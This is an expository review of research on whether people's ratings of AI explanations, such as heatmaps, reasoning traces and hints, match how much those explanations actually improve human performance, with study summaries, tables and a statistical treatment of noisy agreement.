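# Whether people can judge how useful AI explanations are

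## What it means for an explanation to be useful, and who judges it

Much research on artificial intelligence uses the word "explanation" broadly, to mean anything an AI system shows a person to help them understand its output or do a task. It may be a passage with highlighted words, a written reason, a hint or a step-by-step plan. Developers who want to know whether explanations help usually ask raters to score one explanation or pick the better of two. They can also measure what people achieve with the explanation, which takes longer and costs more. Researchers in machine learning, human-computer interaction and education have compared the two methods and found that their results often disagree.

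A person reads two plans for solving a word problem, says which would help more, and then solves the problem with one of them, which a computer has picked at random. In one such problem, a basketball player scored 345 points in 15 games. In every game she made four free throws, worth one point each, and five two-point shots, and the person must find how many three-pointers she averaged per game. One plan is to subtract the 60 points from free throws and the 150 from two-point shots, convert the remaining 135 points into 45 three-pointers, and divide by 15 games. The other is to divide 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game, subtract the 14 that came from the other shots, and convert the remaining 9 points into three three-pointers. Both plans lead to the right answer.

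In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure with 126 people on 300 math and trivia questions, using plans written by language models. Most people who compared the two basketball plans preferred the first. Of the people who worked with the first plan, 30% answered correctly on the first try, compared with 100% of those who worked with the second. On average, only about seven people worked through each plan, so the figures for this one problem prove little, but they do show that people's preference for a plan and their results with it are separate observations.

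### Usefulness as a difference in performance

The usefulness of an explanation is the difference it makes to a person's measured performance. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give a formal version, which they call the behavioural value of an explanation:

usefulness = E[score with the explanation] − E[score without it]

Here E stands for the expected, or average, value for a given kind of person on a given task. Suppose people solve 70% of a set of problems with a hint and 60% without it. The hint's usefulness is then 10 percentage points. An explanation can also be compared with another explanation, as with the two basketball plans. An explanation that misleads people has negative usefulness.

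Whether an explanation is useful depends heavily on how the task is scored. Guo and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy of a healthy patient scores 0, and a decision against biopsy scores a fixed value in between. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that without an explanation of the AI's risk score, doctors biopsy 40 patients in 100 and find disease in 25, and that with the explanation they biopsy 60 and find disease in 32. If each patient they don't biopsy scores 0.5, the explanation lowers the average score from 0.55 to 0.52 and so does harm. If each such patient scores 0.2, the explanation raises the average from 0.37 to 0.40 and so is useful, although its effect on the doctors' decisions is the same.

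Usefulness also varies with the person. *Plan More, Debug Less* (2025), a study of AI hints in programming education, found that students who asked for planning hints did better than students who asked for none. Hints about optimising code were associated with lower performance on the easier questions, particularly among weaker students, who in most of these cases had misused them to look for bugs. Students chose whether to ask, so these associations may partly reflect which students asked for which hints. Still, it would be hard to give an optimisation hint a single usefulness score that held for every student.

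Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a model's input and output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who sees both and knows how they relate to the truth. So when such an explanation raises a real person's score, that person must not have drawn out everything the input and output contained. Its usefulness depends on what a particular reader would otherwise have missed, which can't be found in the text of the explanation.

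Measuring the difference for a single person runs into a further obstacle. Someone who has solved the basketball problem with one plan cannot solve it afresh with the other, because they now know the answer, as Balepur and colleagues point out about their own study. Researchers get round this by assigning explanations at random and comparing the averages of different groups. The averages leave a good deal open. If 70 people in 100 succeed with a hint and 60 in 100 succeed without it, both of the following invented populations fit the figures:

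| | Right either way | Right only with the hint | Right only without the hint | Wrong either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Population B | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

The hint helps ten people and harms nobody in population A, while in population B it helps forty and harms thirty. A person who got the problem right with the hint might have got it wrong without it, or might have got it right anyway. She never tried the problem without the hint, so when she says it helped her, she is estimating an effect that nobody has observed.

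### Kinds of explanation

The oldest commonly used kinds of explanation deal with a particular output of a model. A heatmap scores the words in a text or the parts of an image and highlights those that supposedly contributed most to the output. LIME and SHAP are two widely used techniques for computing these scores. An explanation by example shows a similar case that the model labelled the same way, or the most similar case that it labelled differently.

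Language models can also explain their answers in writing. A model may produce a reasoning trace, a long run of intermediate text, before it answers, or write a justification afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, observe that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the trace and withhold the trace itself.

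Hints, plans and study aids help people do their own work. A hint addresses a difficulty the person has run into, while a plan sets out steps for the person to carry out. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) describes a model that writes memory aids for vocabulary. For example, "benevolent" sounds like "benefit", and a boss who gives employees benefits is kind.

How performance is measured depends largely on the kind of explanation. A person given a heatmap or a written reason typically has to decide whether to accept the model's answer, or predict what the model will do with a new input (a test called forward simulation). The obvious measure for a plan is whether the person solves the problem and how fast, and for a memory aid for vocabulary, how soon they learn the word.

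### Plausibility, faithfulness, satisfaction and trust

Several other properties of explanations are easy to confuse with usefulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two of them. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. They warn that a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, may take the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If it is not, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

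An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would accept more of the right answers and make better decisions, even though they would learn nothing true about how the model works from the highlighting.

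Guo and colleagues reanalysed data from an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Compared with no explanation, genuine heatmaps raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points (uncertainty range 7 to 13), and heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by about 7 (range 3 to 10). The ranges overlap, so most of the benefit may have had little to do with the information the highlights gave about the model.

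Readers cannot check faithfulness for themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need it, and that human judgement of an explanation therefore measures its plausibility. Technical tests of faithfulness exist, but they are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states that their conclusions vary across tasks and models, and that validating the tests is an open problem.

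*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system or process being explained to them. Its questionnaire asks, among other things, whether the explanation has enough detail and whether it is useful to the user's goals. Users can therefore rate an explanation as useful without anyone having measured whether it helped them. In a small trial, eight volunteers gave higher scores to well-written explanations by experts than to versions that the researchers had deliberately made sparse and partly wrong (averages of 42.75 and 30.00, a difference of borderline statistical significance), which is some evidence that the scale can identify bad explanations. Hoffman and colleagues treat performance separately from satisfaction. They hypothesize that satisfying explanations give users a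 better understanding of the system, which in turn leads to better performance and appropriate trust.

Trust is a person's readiness to rely on the system, and it helps only when the system is right. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) cite a review of 73 papers for the view that trust, understanding, usefulness and performance are related but not interchangeable. In their experiment with 200 people, those who reported more trust in a text classifier were worse at predicting its output when the analysis controlled for their other ratings.

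Palod and colleagues ran an experiment in which explanations had some of these properties but not others. They gave high-school graduates eight hard problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Different groups saw different explanations. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it.

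| What people saw | Rated helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | not asked | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

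People rated the argument for the answer highest, although a second model had written it afterwards, independently of the reasoning that produced the answer. It made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Compared with no explanation, it raised the share of correct judgements by about 4.5 points, while the reasoning trace, which people rated lowest, raised it by about 6.6. Each group had only 25 people, so gaps of this size could be chance. Also, the rating question was about understanding the AI, which is not quite the same as catching its mistakes. Still, the experiment shows that one explanation can be rated much higher than another without a comparable lead in performance.

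### Four kinds of judgement

A person may rate how useful an explanation is to themselves or to someone else, and may do so before or after anyone has used it. The rater has quite different information in each of these four cases.

The people who compared basketball plans judged in advance which would help them. They knew their own strengths, but they had to predict how the work would go, including where they might make mistakes. Students in the vocabulary study made a similar prediction about which of two memory aids would better help them learn a word, but only after they had answered the flashcard correctly and no longer needed the help. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* introduced the terms "expressed preference" for the output that people say is more helpful and "observed preference" for the output that led to better results when people used it. In the vocabulary study, better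 results meant learning the word in fewer attempts.

A person who judges for herself after using an explanation has more evidence, because she knows how the work went and perhaps whether she succeeded. Hoffman and colleagues intend their satisfaction questionnaire to be used at this point. But she still doesn't know how the work would have gone without the explanation, and her guess can be badly wrong. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a study in which experienced software developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

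In evaluations of language models, raters normally judge responses on behalf of users without putting the responses to use themselves. The instructions in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tell raters to imagine that they had sent the prompt and to say how happy they would be with each response. Such raters lack the user's own knowledge of what they need, and they don't experience the result of using the response. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, call this the third-party perspective and argue that evaluations should add the first-person view of the person working with the model.

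An outsider can also judge afterwards, from records of what other people did. Lee and colleagues record the whole interaction for this purpose, including how many queries a user made. A teacher can judge in a similar way after seeing one class work with a hint and another work without it. Only the teacher, among these raters, has evidence of what happens both with and without the hint, though it comes from different pupils, and she is then close to measuring usefulness instead of rating it.

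### Why developers rely on ratings

Ratings given before use are quick and cheap. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), a study of how memories about a user change a language model's reasoning, had three annotators score the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. The researchers paid 0.12 per job and threw out answers that took less than ten seconds. Balepur and colleagues spent $4,000 on their user study and had to build an interface with a calculator and a search tool. They chose mathematics and trivia because the answers are easy to check. An essay or a piece of advice may have no agreed result to measure, but a rater can still give an opinion on it.

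Developers then use these ratings to train language models to produce responses that people prefer, through methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena also rank models by users' votes between pairs of responses. Preferences may deserve some weight in their own right. Students may reasonably not want a bizarre or offensive memory aid, even if it works, and Balepur and colleagues warn that developers who consider only how much a response measurably helps users risk being paternalistic.

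A developer can go wrong by treating people's preference for an explanation as proof that it helps them. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback may work against faithful explanations because it rewards what people find convincing. This is a conjecture about the cause, not a finding, but the mechanism is simple. If raters reward explanations for reading well, training will produce explanations that read better, and later ratings of the same kind will show progress whether or not people solve more problems or catch more errors.

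## How usefulness is measured

To find out whether people's ratings of an explanation match its usefulness, researchers have to test what people can do with it. They use several tests, and an explanation that helps in one may make no difference in another.

Most evaluations of explanations are based on a three-level scheme that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In an application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task: doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, or students who had homework hints take a test afterwards. In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. A functionally-grounded evaluation has no human participants. Researchers calculate some property of the explanation, such as how few features it mentions, and treat it as a sign of quality.

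Tests on real tasks give the strongest evidence but cost the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore wanted researchers to find out which simplified tasks and calculated properties predict results on real tasks, which they listed as an open problem. Their examples of simplified tasks include predicting a model's output and "binary forced choice", in which people pick the better of two explanations. Their scheme thus puts a kind of rating in the same category as tests with right and wrong answers.

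### Forward simulation

In the simplest form of forward simulation, people see each input with an explanation and predict the model's output. The score is the share of predictions that match the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

This simple version is flawed because many explanations reveal the model's answer, as Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. LIME, for example, reports the model's predicted probability along with its word scores, so a reader can copy the prediction. People can also match the model by using their own knowledge. If a model classifies film reviews correctly 90% of the time, someone who reads and correctly judges every review will match it 90% of the time without learning anything about the model.

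Hase and Bansal designed a test that avoids both problems. Participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions, and then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions for the same new inputs. Participants never saw explanations for the test items, and the model was wrong on half of those items, so anyone who always guessed the true label would score only 50%. Hase and Bansal measured the usefulness of the explanations by the gain in accuracy from the first round to the second. Participants couldn't look back at the examples while predicting, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned.

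In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues objected that everyone in this design sees the explanations second, so practice may account for some of the gain. In their own experiments, with 1,150 people, each person saw only one kind of explanation or none. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without any explanation. They did this three times and could look back at the training images during the tests. One group trained with heatmaps that marked visually striking parts of each image and had nothing to do with the model. This group tested whether any highlighting would help, perhaps by making people pay more attention.

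The experiments covered three pairs of classes. One model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, to tell huskies from wolves. Another told two plant families apart by their leaves, which is hard for non-experts. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests for some of the groups. Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and Saliency are techniques for making heatmaps.

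| Seen in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

Grad-CAM helped people a great deal with the huskies and wolves. Saliency was among the weakest of the six techniques there, with no statistically significant benefit, but it was one of the best for leaves. None of the six helped with the foxes. Researchers therefore cannot measure an explanation technique's usefulness on one model and assume it will be the same on others.

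Colin and colleagues also used these results to check a common functionally-grounded measure of faithfulness, which removes the pixels that a heatmap ranks as most important and records how far the model's score for its answer falls. A larger fall counts as greater faithfulness. Heatmaps that did well on this measure were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful. The resemblance between the highlighted regions of the two classes was a better predictor, with heatmaps helping less when the regions looked more alike. A plausible reason is that a heatmap can show that a model uses a fox's ear, but not whether it responds to the ear's width or its pointed tip. However, the study used only three pairs of classes, so some other difference between them could be responsible.

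Forward simulation tests whether people can predict a model's output, but not what they do with that understanding. Someone who has worked out that a model identifies wolves by the snow in the background can predict its output well, but her score doesn't show whether she would overrule the model when it mistakes a husky for a wolf.

### Counterfactual simulation

In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts how the output would change if the input changed. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking people what they would have to change to get a different output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a test of this kind, in which the user edits one attribute of a case and succeeds if the AI's prediction changes.

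Hase and Bansal edited the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output, which is easier to do on a large scale. In one example, the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The model classified both as positive. Participants made each prediction once without an explanation and once with an explanation of the original output. About half of the edits changed the model's output, so someone who always predicted no change would be right only about half the time. As the example shows, automatic editing can produce sentences that no reviewer would write.

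How useful explanations appear depends partly on how the test questions are edited. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a yes/no question and a "robot's" answer, then asked them to predict its answer to an edited follow-up, such as "Do some birds fly?" after "Do all birds fly?" In a second phase, people also saw the robot's explanation of its first answer. Each of the 50 questions had seven follow-ups, produced by seven different methods. Language models did the same task. Explanations improved the predictions of both people and models, but how much depended on the type of follow-up. When the follow-up contained extra background facts, the stronger of two models already predicted 63% of the answers correctly without an explanation, which left less room for improvement.

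*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also compares accuracy with and without explanations, and notes that an influential earlier version of the test measured accuracy only with them.

Results also depend on how capable the predictor is. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger model's by about 15. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from language models trained to explain their own behaviour helped weak models predict that behaviour but made strong models worse at it. The explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong, and a strong model that relied on them did worse than it would have without them.

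An explanation can raise the score without revealing much about the model it explains. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had one language model predict how others would answer questions about a Wikipedia passage. A model's step-by-step reasoning about one question helped to predict its answer to another. Reading Llama-3-8B's reasoning raised the predictor's rate of exact matches with that model's answers by 24 percentage points. The same reasoning raised the rate for two other models by about 18 points, so most of the benefit must have come from what it revealed about the passage.

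The same experiment separated the content of explanations from their style. Inserting the passage's most influential sentence into a fixed template raised exact matches by 10 to 17 points, while having a language model rewrite the highlighted evidence as fluent prose raised them by only about 2. Hong and Roth say they don't know how closely a language model's predictions match those of human readers, so tests with people would have to confirm these results.

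### Decisions made with an AI's advice

People who use AI at work rarely need to predict its output, because they can see it. They have their own decision to make and can choose how much attention to give the AI. Researchers test this situation by giving participants a case, the AI's recommendation and sometimes an explanation, then scoring whether their final decisions are correct. They also score the cases where the AI was wrong separately, because a person who accepts every recommendation will be correct whenever the AI is but will catch none of its errors.

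Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, tested whether results from simulation carry over to such decisions. They showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients in each. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. For half of the photographs, its explanation was a set of four plates it had classed as similar, and for the other half it was a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

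In the first experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision from its explanation. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task, though Doshi-Velez and Kim use that term for evaluations without people. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendations, and 18 had no AI.

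| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Predicted it correctly | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Found this AI more helpful | 32% | 68% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Most people in the prediction experiment said that if they had to assess the fat content of food, they would rather work with the AI that showed similar plates. Most of the people who actually did that work preferred the AI that listed ingredients, but they were 15 points worse at catching its errors than the other AI's. Nothing in the prediction scores had suggested this difference.

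The ratings therefore did not show which explanation better protected people against bad advice. They were less misleading about overall accuracy, which Buçinca and colleagues found did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. By the figures in the table, people were right about 74% of the time with similar plates and 73% with ingredients. The gap was small because the AI was usually right. If it had been wrong half the time and people had behaved the same way, the gap would have been 6 percentage points.

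The groups without explanations matter too. Participants were right 46% of the time with no AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with recommendations and explanations. Without the recommendations-only group, researchers might have credited the explanations with the whole 28-point gain, when adding them contributed only about 6 points. That estimate is rough because the recommendations-only group had only 19 people.

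The experiments covered only two kinds of explanation and one topic, which is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, although Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. They also had 11 people make the decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction experiment had. The researchers suspect that thinking aloud and predicting the AI both make people study explanations they would otherwise skim. If so, simulation measures how much people can get from an explanation when they have to pay attention to it, which may be more than they get from it at work.

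### Tests after the help is removed

A person can make better decisions by following an AI's advice and remember nothing afterwards. A tutor's hint that had this effect would be a failure, so a learning test measures how people perform once the help is removed. Colin and colleagues hide the heatmaps during their test, but their participants are learning about a model. A test of learning about the subject itself compares people's unaided performance before and after they get help.

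In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) recruited 1,200 people to identify three easily confused species of wild bee. Participants labelled ten photographs by themselves, then ten with help from an AI, then ten more by themselves. In the middle phase, one of the six groups saw only the AI's prediction, and another saw the prediction and the AI's confidence in it. The other four also saw explanations, which showed either similar photographs or visual features that did or didn't count towards the prediction.

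Accuracy rose in all six groups when the AI was helping, then fell back in the last phase to about where it had started, so there was no clear sign that anyone had learned to recognise the bees. The groups with explanations did no better in the middle phase than those that saw only predictions. Explanations that showed similar photographs also made people more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers. The two groups that saw these photographs accepted them 63% and 69% of the time, compared with 47% and 52% in the groups without explanations.

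In one respect, this is the opposite of what Buçinca and colleagues found. In their study, seeing similar plates of food helped people catch errors better than seeing a list of ingredients did. Examples alone are evidently not a safeguard, because people have to notice that the examples differ from the case they are judging. Most people find that easier with plates of food than with bees.

The lack of learning is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests. Participants had help with only ten photographs, which gave them little chance to learn. Chiaburu and colleagues note that people may have been tired in the last phase, which could have hidden a small improvement. No group worked through all thirty photographs without AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the help from the effects of practice and fatigue. Comparing such a group's final scores with those of the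 groups that had help would measure how useful the help was for learning.

### How researchers collect ratings

The most common format is the Likert item, a statement or question that people answer on a numbered scale. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to rate the statement "This AI helped me assess the percent fat content" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Hase and Bansal used a scale from 1 to 7 for the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Explanation satisfaction scales, such as the one by Hoffman and colleagues, combine several such items into one score.

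The two questions measure different things. A person may see why a system made a mistake and rate the explanation highly, even though the system didn't help her. Hase and Bansal told participants to rate explanations this way, whether or not the model was correct. The item about fat content covers the AI as a whole, so the answer reflects the recommendation as well as the explanation. People who saw no explanations still gave the AI an average helpfulness rating of 3.26, compared with 3.78 among those who saw them.

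People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 4 may be another's 5. Hase and Bansal therefore analysed their ratings again after adjusting for each person's average and spread. A pairwise choice avoids the problem because each person compares two explanations directly. When the 65 people in the food experiment rated the two AIs separately for helpfulness, the averages were 3.92 for ingredients and 3.65 for similar plates, a difference of borderline significance. When the same people had to choose between the two, 68% picked the ingredients, a clearly significant result. But a pairwise choice doesn't show how much better one explanation is, or whether both are useless.

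Researchers also have to decide how often to ask each question. Buçinca and colleagues asked about understanding after every photograph, about trust after every four and about helpfulness after every twelve.

### How noise limits agreement

Suppose people choose which of two hints they think is more useful, and an experiment then tests which hint leads to better results. Counting how often their choice matches the result is an imperfect measure of their judgment, because the result can also be wrong, especially if only a few participants tried each hint.

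Let *a* be the probability that a judge picks the hint that is really more useful, and *r* the probability that the experiment does. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, then

expected agreement = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

If the judge's accuracy is *a* = 0.75 and the experiment's is *r* = 0.6, both are right in 45% of cases and both are wrong in 10%, so they agree 55% of the time. This is only slightly more often than a coin toss would agree with the experiment. Even a perfect judge would agree with it only 60% of the time. If *r* were 0.5, agreement would be 50% whatever the judge's accuracy.

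Values of *r* this low are realistic. Suppose one hint leads 70% of people to the right answer and another leads 60%. Suppose also that seven people try each hint, about as many as tried each plan in the study by Balepur and colleagues. The better hint will do better in the experiment about 55% of the time, do worse 25% of the time, and tie 20% of the time. If a coin toss settles the ties, *r* is about 0.65, and a judge who is right 75% of the time will agree with the experiment 57% or 58% of the time. With 100 people per hint, *r* rises to about 0.93 and agreement to about 71%.

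The formula can also be used to estimate a judge's accuracy from their agreement rate. Agreement of 55% implies a judge who is right 75% of the time if *r* is 0.6, but only 56% of the time if *r* is 0.9. Near-chance agreement is therefore hard to interpret without estimating *r*. Researchers can do this by splitting their participants at random into two halves and checking how often both halves favour the same hint. If each half is right with probability *h*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability *h*² + (1 − *h*)². If the halves agree 52% of the time, the estimate of *h* is about 0.6, and the full sample will be somewhat more reliable.

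The formula assumes that judges and experiments make errors independently. If they tend to go wrong on the same pairs of hints, they will agree more often than the formula predicts, and the judges will look better than they are. This could happen if a hint that people like also makes them try harder during the experiment. Noise also does not show that people are good judges, since a judge who is guessing would produce much the same near-chance agreement. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predicted people's success in simulation, but they noted that this did not rule out an association.

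## Ratings compared with how well people predict the model

Researchers can compare ratings with prediction accuracy by having the same people rate explanations of a model's outputs and predict its outputs. In Hase and Bansal's simulation tests, undergraduates did both. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

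Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed the words or personal details that counted most for or against the prediction. Anchor gave a rule that nearly always led to the same prediction. A prototype explanation showed a similar known case, and a decision-boundary explanation showed a series of small edits that would reverse the prediction. The composite explanation combined all four. Students rated, from 1 to 7, how well the explanations showed why the model gave its output. The table shows the average ratings next to the change in accuracy, in percentage points, across the forward and counterfactual tests combined.

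| Explanation | Reviews: change | Reviews: rating | Income: change | Income: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.78 | +11.3 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | 3.86 | +5.0 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.45 | +1.7 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 3.85 | +5.3 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | 4.47 | +0.3 | 5.10 |

Only LIME's gain on the income records was statistically significant, and LIME also had the highest rating there. The composite had the second-highest rating for those records but hardly changed accuracy. The margins of error on these changes in accuracy were 9 to 13 points, so most of the ranking by accuracy could be due to chance. No single rating could have matched the results of both tests, because prototype explanations significantly raised accuracy in the counterfactual test, by 9.5 points, but had no measurable effect on it in the forward test.

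Hase and Bansal then checked whether higher ratings went with correct predictions in the counterfactual test. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. For income records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Both ranges include zero, so the study found no evidence that ratings predict success, but they also include effects large enough to matter. If each one-point increase in rating went with a five-point increase in accuracy, people would be about 20 points more accurate with explanations they rated 6 than with those they rated 2. The analysis also used accuracy with the explanation rather than the improvement over accuracy without it, so a high rating on an easy item would count as evidence that ratings predict success even if the explanation had added nothing.

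One test item shows how an explanation can deserve a good rating and still not help people predict the model. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as sufficient reason. A student could fairly say that this showed why the model gave its output. The edited review began "A teary film", so Anchor's rule no longer applied, and the model's output changed to negative. Only 7 of 13 students predicted this after seeing explanations, and none of the five methods improved on their earlier predictions.

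### Heatmaps of known correctness

Hase and Bansal did not know how faithful their explanations were, so they could not tell whether people rate faithful explanations more reliably than unfaithful ones. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled faithfulness directly. The researchers generated random wavy lines and added to each either a peak (class A) or a dip (class B) that took up 15% of its length. The rest of the line had random peaks and dips of similar size, so people could not easily spot the added one. A simulated AI always classified the line by the added peak or dip.

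A heatmap marked the part of the line that the AI had supposedly used. It didn't show whether that part held a peak or a dip, so people still had to look at the line and work out the rule. For one group the heatmap covered the right region. For three other groups the researchers moved it sideways, so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right region. The 200 participants, all with university degrees, made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without it, seeing heatmaps throughout. Guessing would score 50% on average.

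| Correctness of heatmap | Average test accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 of 48 |

People shown heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct did clearly worse than people shown fully correct ones, and none of them scored above 75%. The comparison between 85% and 100% correct heatmaps was inconclusive. Even with fully correct heatmaps, people split into two groups, one scoring high and the other close to chance.

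After the test, participants rated five statements adapted from the satisfaction questionnaire by Hoffman and colleagues. Baer and colleagues compared these ratings with accuracy using correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Averaged across the four groups, the ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83), but their correlations with accuracy were at most 0.24. People who gave one statement a high rating tended to rate the others highly too, whether or not they could predict the AI. In the 70% group, where accuracy was barely above chance, 40% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

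The correlations behind this average differed between groups. Ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 in the group with fully correct heatmaps, but most correlations in the other groups were close to zero. Baer and colleagues also split the group with fully correct heatmaps at a score of 80%. The correlations were 0.21 to 0.33 among the 23 people at or above that score and −0.15 to 0.10 among the 28 below it. Ratings thus seemed to track accuracy only when the explanation was right and the person had learned from it.

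The researchers registered their comparisons of accuracy in advance, but this analysis was exploratory, and the groups were small for it. With 51 people, the margin of error for a correlation of 0.28 runs from about 0 to 0.5. The helpfulness rating correlated with accuracy at 0.25 in the 85% group and 0.22 in the 55% group. Baer and colleagues attribute these two exceptions to chance, but they are not much lower than the weakest correlation in the group with fully correct heatmaps.

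Luck in the test scores also explains part of the pattern. If everyone guesses on 20 questions, their scores will have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The standard deviations in the 70% and 55% groups were only slightly higher, so most of the differences between people in those groups were luck, which no rating could have tracked. The 85% group is better evidence because its scores varied far more than guessing would produce, yet most of its ratings still had almost no relationship with accuracy.

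A sincere rating can also differ from how well someone predicts the AI because prediction is only one kind of understanding. Of the 23 people who scored at least 80% with fully correct heatmaps, 12 could describe the pattern that the AI used, nine described a wrong one and two reported none. One of the other 11 might correctly say she didn't understand the AI, although she could predict it well.

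### Predicting when a system will fail

The simulated AI in that experiment never made a mistake, but people who use real systems often need to know when the system will be wrong. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could predict this. Its system answered questions about photographs, such as "What is the man doing?" Participants saw the photograph and the question but not the answer, and predicted whether the system would get it right. In some trials they also saw explanations, such as a heatmap of the parts of the photograph the system was using or a written description of the relevant objects, and rated how helpful each one was before making their prediction. The 90 participants completed more than 10,000 trials.

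People with explanations predicted better overall than people without them, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the system was wrong. People who rated an explanation higher predicted more accurately when the system was right but less accurately when it was wrong. The graph's caption swaps these two cases, but the results and conclusion both give the direction reported here. The abstract mentions only a strong correlation between ratings and accuracy. It omits that higher ratings went with less accurate predictions when the system was wrong, which is the finding that matters most for safety.

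A simple mechanism would produce this pattern even if ratings contained no information about usefulness. Perhaps people who find an explanation sensible both rate it highly and expect the system to succeed. Suppose they predict success 80% of the time after a high rating and 50% of the time after a low one. When the system is right, 80% of the predictions that follow high ratings are correct, against 50% of those that follow low ratings. When it is wrong, the figures are 20% and 50%. The overall relationship then depends on how good the system is:

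| Share of questions the system gets right | Correct predictions after a high rating | Correct predictions after a low rating |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 38% | 50% |

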